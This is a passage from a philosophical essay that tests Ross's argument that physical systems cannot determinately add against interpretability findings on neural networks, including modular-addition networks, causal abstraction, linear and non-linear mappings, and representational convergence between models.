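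Ross concluded instead that the example shows only what a machine lacks, because he thought people plainly do add. However many sums a calculator gets right, it might be computing a function that differs from addition only after the calculator has worn out. In one of Ross's examples, the function's answers become 1 too high, but only after 10⁴⁰ years. He argued that if nothing settles which of two incompatible functions a machine computes, it computes neither and only simulates them.

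He believed the argument extends to all thinking. For example, a critic could say that a brain state might represent either justice or "quustice", which is the same as justice except that every verdict by a court with more than 57 judges counts as unjust.

One possible objection is that Ross confuses a thought with its content. A thought about a red car isn't red, and the philosopher Robert Pasnau accuses Thomas Aquinas of a similar mistake when Aquinas argues that the intellect is immaterial because it grasps universals. Feser replies that Ross is describing the thinking itself. On Ross's view, a person who is really adding is doing something that would give the right sum for any pair of numbers. Saying that a brain stores only a representation of addition therefore doesn't answer Ross, because he can ask what makes it represent addition rather than quaddition.

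### Do people really add?

A materialist can question the first premise. In a debate with Feser, the physicist Robert Oerter imagined a woman called Hilda who can add. He argued that if Ross's reasoning shows that a calculator can't add, it also shows that Hilda can't. She will do only finitely many sums in her life, and they will all fit some version of quaddition.

Feser answers that this follows only if Hilda is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Ross starts from the premise that she adds and infers that she isn't purely physical. Feser is right that this isn't circular, but the argument requires Hilda to add in a very demanding sense, one that excludes every possible version of quaddition. We have much better evidence that she adds in the ordinary sense, and a materialist can explain all of it: she answers 125, corrects herself when she forgets to carry a digit, and would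 be baffled by anyone who answered 5.

Ross thought that giving up the demanding sense would be ruinous. He argued that if people only approximate valid reasoning, then none of their arguments is valid, including any argument against him. He also argued that denying that anyone adds requires knowing exactly what adding is, and that knowing this is already a determinate thought.

The claim about validity is the weaker of the two. *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (Feser, 2017) discusses a reply by the philosopher Peter Dillard, who says that whether a conclusion follows from its premises has nothing to do with facts about human thinking. Feser responds that people's thoughts still have to follow valid patterns for their reasoning to be any good. But the string-matching machine described earlier never derives a false sentence from true ones, for any strings it can store. A thinker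 built this way could rely on its arguments even if no fact determined what it would do with strings too long to store.

Ross's other claim is harder to answer, because someone who says that nobody really adds does seem to be thinking of addition and not quaddition. The materialist can say that the word "addition" in that sentence is only as determinate as it is in ordinary speech, which is enough to distinguish addition from quaddition. Feser wants more than this, because he holds that in acts of the intellect there is no gap between a thought and its content, and so no question about what the thought means. His view gives the intellect the property that Ross needs but doesn't explain how anything, physical or not, could have it. A materialist could equally assert, without explanation, that a certain brain state is about addition.

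### What we can know and what is so

Dillard mainly objects that Ross has shown only a limit on what we can know, and Oerter at first made a similar objection. Dillard invents a process called "schmitosis", which is exactly like mitosis, in which a cell copies its chromosomes and divides, except that after some enormous number of divisions the new cells get entirely different chromosomes. Everything biologists have seen cells do fits both descriptions. We don't infer from this that cells are doing neither, or that cell division isn't physical.

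Feser says the comparison fails because thoughts have meaning and mitosis doesn't. But Ross didn't restrict his second premise to things with meanings. He says a falling object fits some rival law just as well as it fits the law of falling bodies.

Dillard and Oerter are partly right, because a calculator's circuits determine what it would display for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever enters that sum. To compute quus, it would need a part that checks whether either number is 57 or more, and an engineer can open the case and see that there isn't one. Similarly, a calculator that started adding 1 after 10⁴⁰ years would need something that keeps track of time. We may not know all the physical facts about a machine, but together they rule out far more rival functions than its past answers do.

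We can't tell from a machine's physical properties which of its answers are correct. Kripke pointed out that a machine that suddenly displays 5 has broken down if its program is for addition, but is working perfectly if its program is for quaddition. Feser argues that nothing in the machine's physical properties determines which program it has. We would have to ask the programmer, and the sceptic can then ask what the programmer meant.

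Function-based theories of content offer an answer that doesn't require a programmer. On these theories, 5 is a mistake for Hilda because of how she learned arithmetic. Her teachers corrected sums that didn't agree with addition, and the method she learned applies to large and small numbers in the same way. Neither the corrections nor the method would be enough alone, because the finitely many corrections also fit some version of quaddition, and the method doesn't determine what counts as misapplying it. The main disagreement is over whether the two together are enough. Ross would say that they still leave some rivals to addition open, and a materialist can reply that those rivals differ from addition only in cases that Hilda's method couldn't reach.

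### A network that researchers can test completely

The small network that learned addition modulo 113 is a good test of Ross's second premise, because it can receive only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Each pair has 113 possible answers, so the network could compute any of 113 to the power of 12,769 different functions, a number with 26,216 digits. A researcher can run every pair and eliminate all but one of these functions. If every answer is correct, no untested pairs remain on which the network could follow an equivalent of quus instead of addition modulo 113.

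Ross denied that anyone could supply all the cases of a function, because even a complete list of sums could be worked through again in a different order. But repeating the sums produces no new cases. He also argued, with a better example, that outputs alone can't show that something is adding. A device that fetches each answer from an address and hands it over in a sealed envelope could give the same answers as addition without adding anything.

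The network isn't like that device, because researchers have shown that it finds its answers by combining rotations. They therefore know how it works as well as what it does in every case. A rival could still differ from addition after the network's memory has been damaged. This is Kripke's question about breakdowns again, and the network's training gives a reason to count the new answers as errors.

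What complete testing leaves open is what the symbols stand for. Suppose we relabel each number n with the remainder of 4ⁿ after division by 227:

| Usual label | New label |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4² = 16 |
| 3 | 4³ = 64 |
| 5 | 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 116 |

The network's answer to 2 + 3 is 5. With the new labels, its answer to 16 × 64 is 116, which is the correct remainder after dividing 1,024 by 227. All 113 labels are different, and all 12,769 sums become correct multiplications. Looking inside the network doesn't tell us whether it is adding or multiplying, because the same rotations would carry out the multiplication. Even if we say the network is adding, we can number its symbols in 112 different ways. For example, we could double every number, so that 7 + 8 = 15 becomes 14 + 16 = 30.

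Much simpler devices have the same problem. Dillard objected to Ross that there is a determinate difference between an and-gate and an or-gate, two of the basic circuits in a computer. But a gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for "true". If low stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. Dillard is right that there is a determinate fact about the gate's voltages, but there is no such fact about which logical operation it performs.

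Connecting a device to its surroundings reduces the number of plausible interpretations of its states. The philosopher Brian Leftow suggests that physical facts outside the brain could help determine what a thought is about, even if facts inside the brain can't. Suppose a machine counts the marbles in two trays, passes the totals to the network, and releases the number of marbles given by the network's answer. With two marbles in one tray and three in the other, it releases five. The multiplication labels are now irrelevant to the machine's purpose.

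Feser answers with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts. So facts about the speaker's surroundings don't exclude every alternative. That may be true, but it is a much smaller problem than the one Ross started with, because a state that might represent either rabbits or undetached rabbit parts at least doesn't represent justice.

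### Does every system run every program?

Relabelling changes what a computation is about but keeps its structure. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that even this structure is too easy to find in physical systems. Suppose a stone warms from 10 to 13 degrees, one degree at a time, and a simple program goes through states A, B, A, B. If we pair 10 and 12 degrees with A, and 11 and 13 degrees with B, the stone has run the program. With enough freedom to choose the pairing, almost any physical system seems to run almost any program. This triviality argument has much in common with Newman's objection about the contents of the drawer.

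The usual reply is that running a program also involves what would have happened if things had been different. If the program had started in state B, it would have gone to state A, but nothing in the stone corresponds to this. In the 1990s, Chalmers added that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the program.

Causal abstraction is a precise version of this reply. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a variable and changing the matching activations always have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether the relation within one pair of objects, same or different, is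 also the relation within a second pair.

One algorithm for this task works out the relation within each pair and then compares the two relations. Given two circles, and then a star and a moon, it stores "same" and "different" and returns "no". If the first pair were a circle and a square, it would store "different" for that pair. If we copy that value into the first problem, the algorithm has "different" twice and returns "yes". Researchers make the corresponding swap in a network by taking the activations that the mapping pairs with that variable in one run and copying them into another. Intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

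This is a much stricter requirement than Putnam's stone could meet. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it too becomes trivial if there are no limits on the mapping. Their theorem applies to any network that performs a task correctly and any algorithm for the same task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list.
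- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Under these conditions, some mapping always gives an intervention accuracy of 100%. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can do most of the computing itself, by recovering the original inputs from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would output after the swap, and setting the activations so that the network produces that output.

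The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Language models with random weights, which had learned no English, reached 100% intervention accuracy when the mapping was flexible enough. So a perfect score doesn't show that a network has learned an algorithm, let alone that it represents anything.

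This has practical limits. For one algorithm in a different task, even the flexible mappings scored about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings for the sentence task on names that hadn't appeared in training, intervention accuracy was low. A mapping that had captured how the model handles the order of names should have worked for new names too.

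Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm. They deny that this makes every algorithm an equally good explanation. Suppose a child succeeds at the matching task with shapes and faces. If she is comparing relations, she should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, if she can tell them apart. An algorithm that matches her brain only through a mapping tailored to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

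Geiger and colleagues tie explanation to our goals, so a critic could object that there is no fact about what the child represents, only a description we find useful. That would bring back the regress that Egan's theory faces. But once we have chosen which new cases matter, there is a fact about whether an algorithm predicts them correctly.

### Would simpler mappings solve the problem?

One way to avoid triviality is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. This excludes mappings that recover the inputs and compute the answers from them. The restriction also fits the evidence from training. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the sentence task, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, while the most flexible mappings were almost perfectly accurate throughout training. The researchers admit that they can't give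 a formal reason for treating the linear result as the true one.

We also can't assume that networks store everything in a linear form. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, each symbol had its own direction, and the size of the activations encoded its position in the sequence, so a linear method could miss part of what they stored.

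Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the model uses this unit. A different direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose these are the activations, with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Unused gender unit | Verb direction | Sum | Next word |
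| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man next to the counter | −3 | −1 | −4 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 3 | −1 | 2 | is |

A linear mapping can treat the sum of the two activations as a single variable. To give the first sentence the second sentence's sum, we add 3 to both activations and get (0, 2). The verb direction is now positive, so the model outputs "are". Giving the second sentence the first sentence's sum produces (0, −4), and the model outputs "is". These swaps make it look as if having a woman as the subject makes the verb plural, although the model never uses the gender unit. The mapping has combined a direction that carries information with an unrelated one that controls the output.

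In this example, we can catch the mistake by testing the model on an ordinary sentence, because without any swap it writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". But the problem also arises in practice. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that a standard search method using only linear mappings found such features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Restricting researchers to simple mappings therefore makes false discoveries harder but doesn't prevent them.

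### Does it help to predict new cases?

Prediction is a better test than simplicity, because a mapping that fits the training examples will often fail on others, as it did with the new names. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating a causally important variable in a model helps predict how the model will behave on variations of a task. In one variation, the task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, but the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

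Prediction also helps with Kripke's question about mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that fits the matching algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A second algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. Under the second algorithm, the network's answer isn't a mistake, just as 5 isn't a mistake for a machine that computes quus. Geiger and colleagues give two possible reasons for preferring the first algorithm anyway. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally predict better what a system will do next.

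Neither reason would satisfy Ross, since any finite number of successful predictions also fits some rival account whose predictions haven't yet differed. But the same is true of every law of nature, and scientists still have good evidence that a stone will fall tomorrow. If Ross's standard rules out that kind of evidence, a materialist can reasonably decline to meet it for brains.

Relabelling is a more serious limit on prediction. We predict the same behaviour in all 12,769 cases whether we describe the modular-addition network as adding remainders or as multiplying powers of 4. Researchers might likewise be able to describe a state in a language model as representing justice or as representing what most people call just. If both descriptions led to the same predictions, no test of the model's behaviour could distinguish between them.

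### Do models agree with one another?

If many different models arrived at the same internal structure, that might seem to show that the structure came from reality rather than from the researchers' choice of mapping. This is the appeal of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Landau and Keren note that Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2024, related it to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world.

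Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why bigger networks are more likely to match by chance. One is the width of their layers, meaning the number of units in each. Some similarity measures compare the whole arrangement of examples in one network with that in another. On these measures, even unrelated networks get a positive score, which rises as layers get wider relative to the number of examples.

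The other concerns the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each require 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each require 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores produced by chance will usually be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper models can seem more alike when they aren't.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples. In a comparison between a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions, for example, a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a boat. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance. They repeated the shuffling many times, choosing the most similar pair of layers each time, and counted only similarity above what chance would typically produce.

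The matches that survived this correction were mostly in which examples were nearest neighbours, not in how the whole set was arranged. One simple measure counts how many of the ten examples nearest to a picture in one network are also among the ten nearest to its caption in the other. With 1,001 examples, unrelated networks would share 10/1,000, or 1%, on average, however wide their layers are. Real networks shared significantly more than chance, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match. For example, two models might both place a rigged trial next to stolen wages, but at different distances.

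Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the standards of agreement by strength. They argue that the original hypothesis claims agreement by the strongest standard, and that overlap between neighbours is among the weakest.

Relabelling also limits what agreement between networks can show. Two networks trained on addition modulo 113 could have identical circles, and we could still read both as multiplying powers of 4. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If we trained a hundred models on the newspapers of the town where nobody objects to slavery, they might all place slave auctions next to cattle markets and far from theft. Landau and Keren suggest studying what particular activations contribute to particular tasks and which later parts of a model use them. For the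 marble machine, that is how we would find out that the network is adding.
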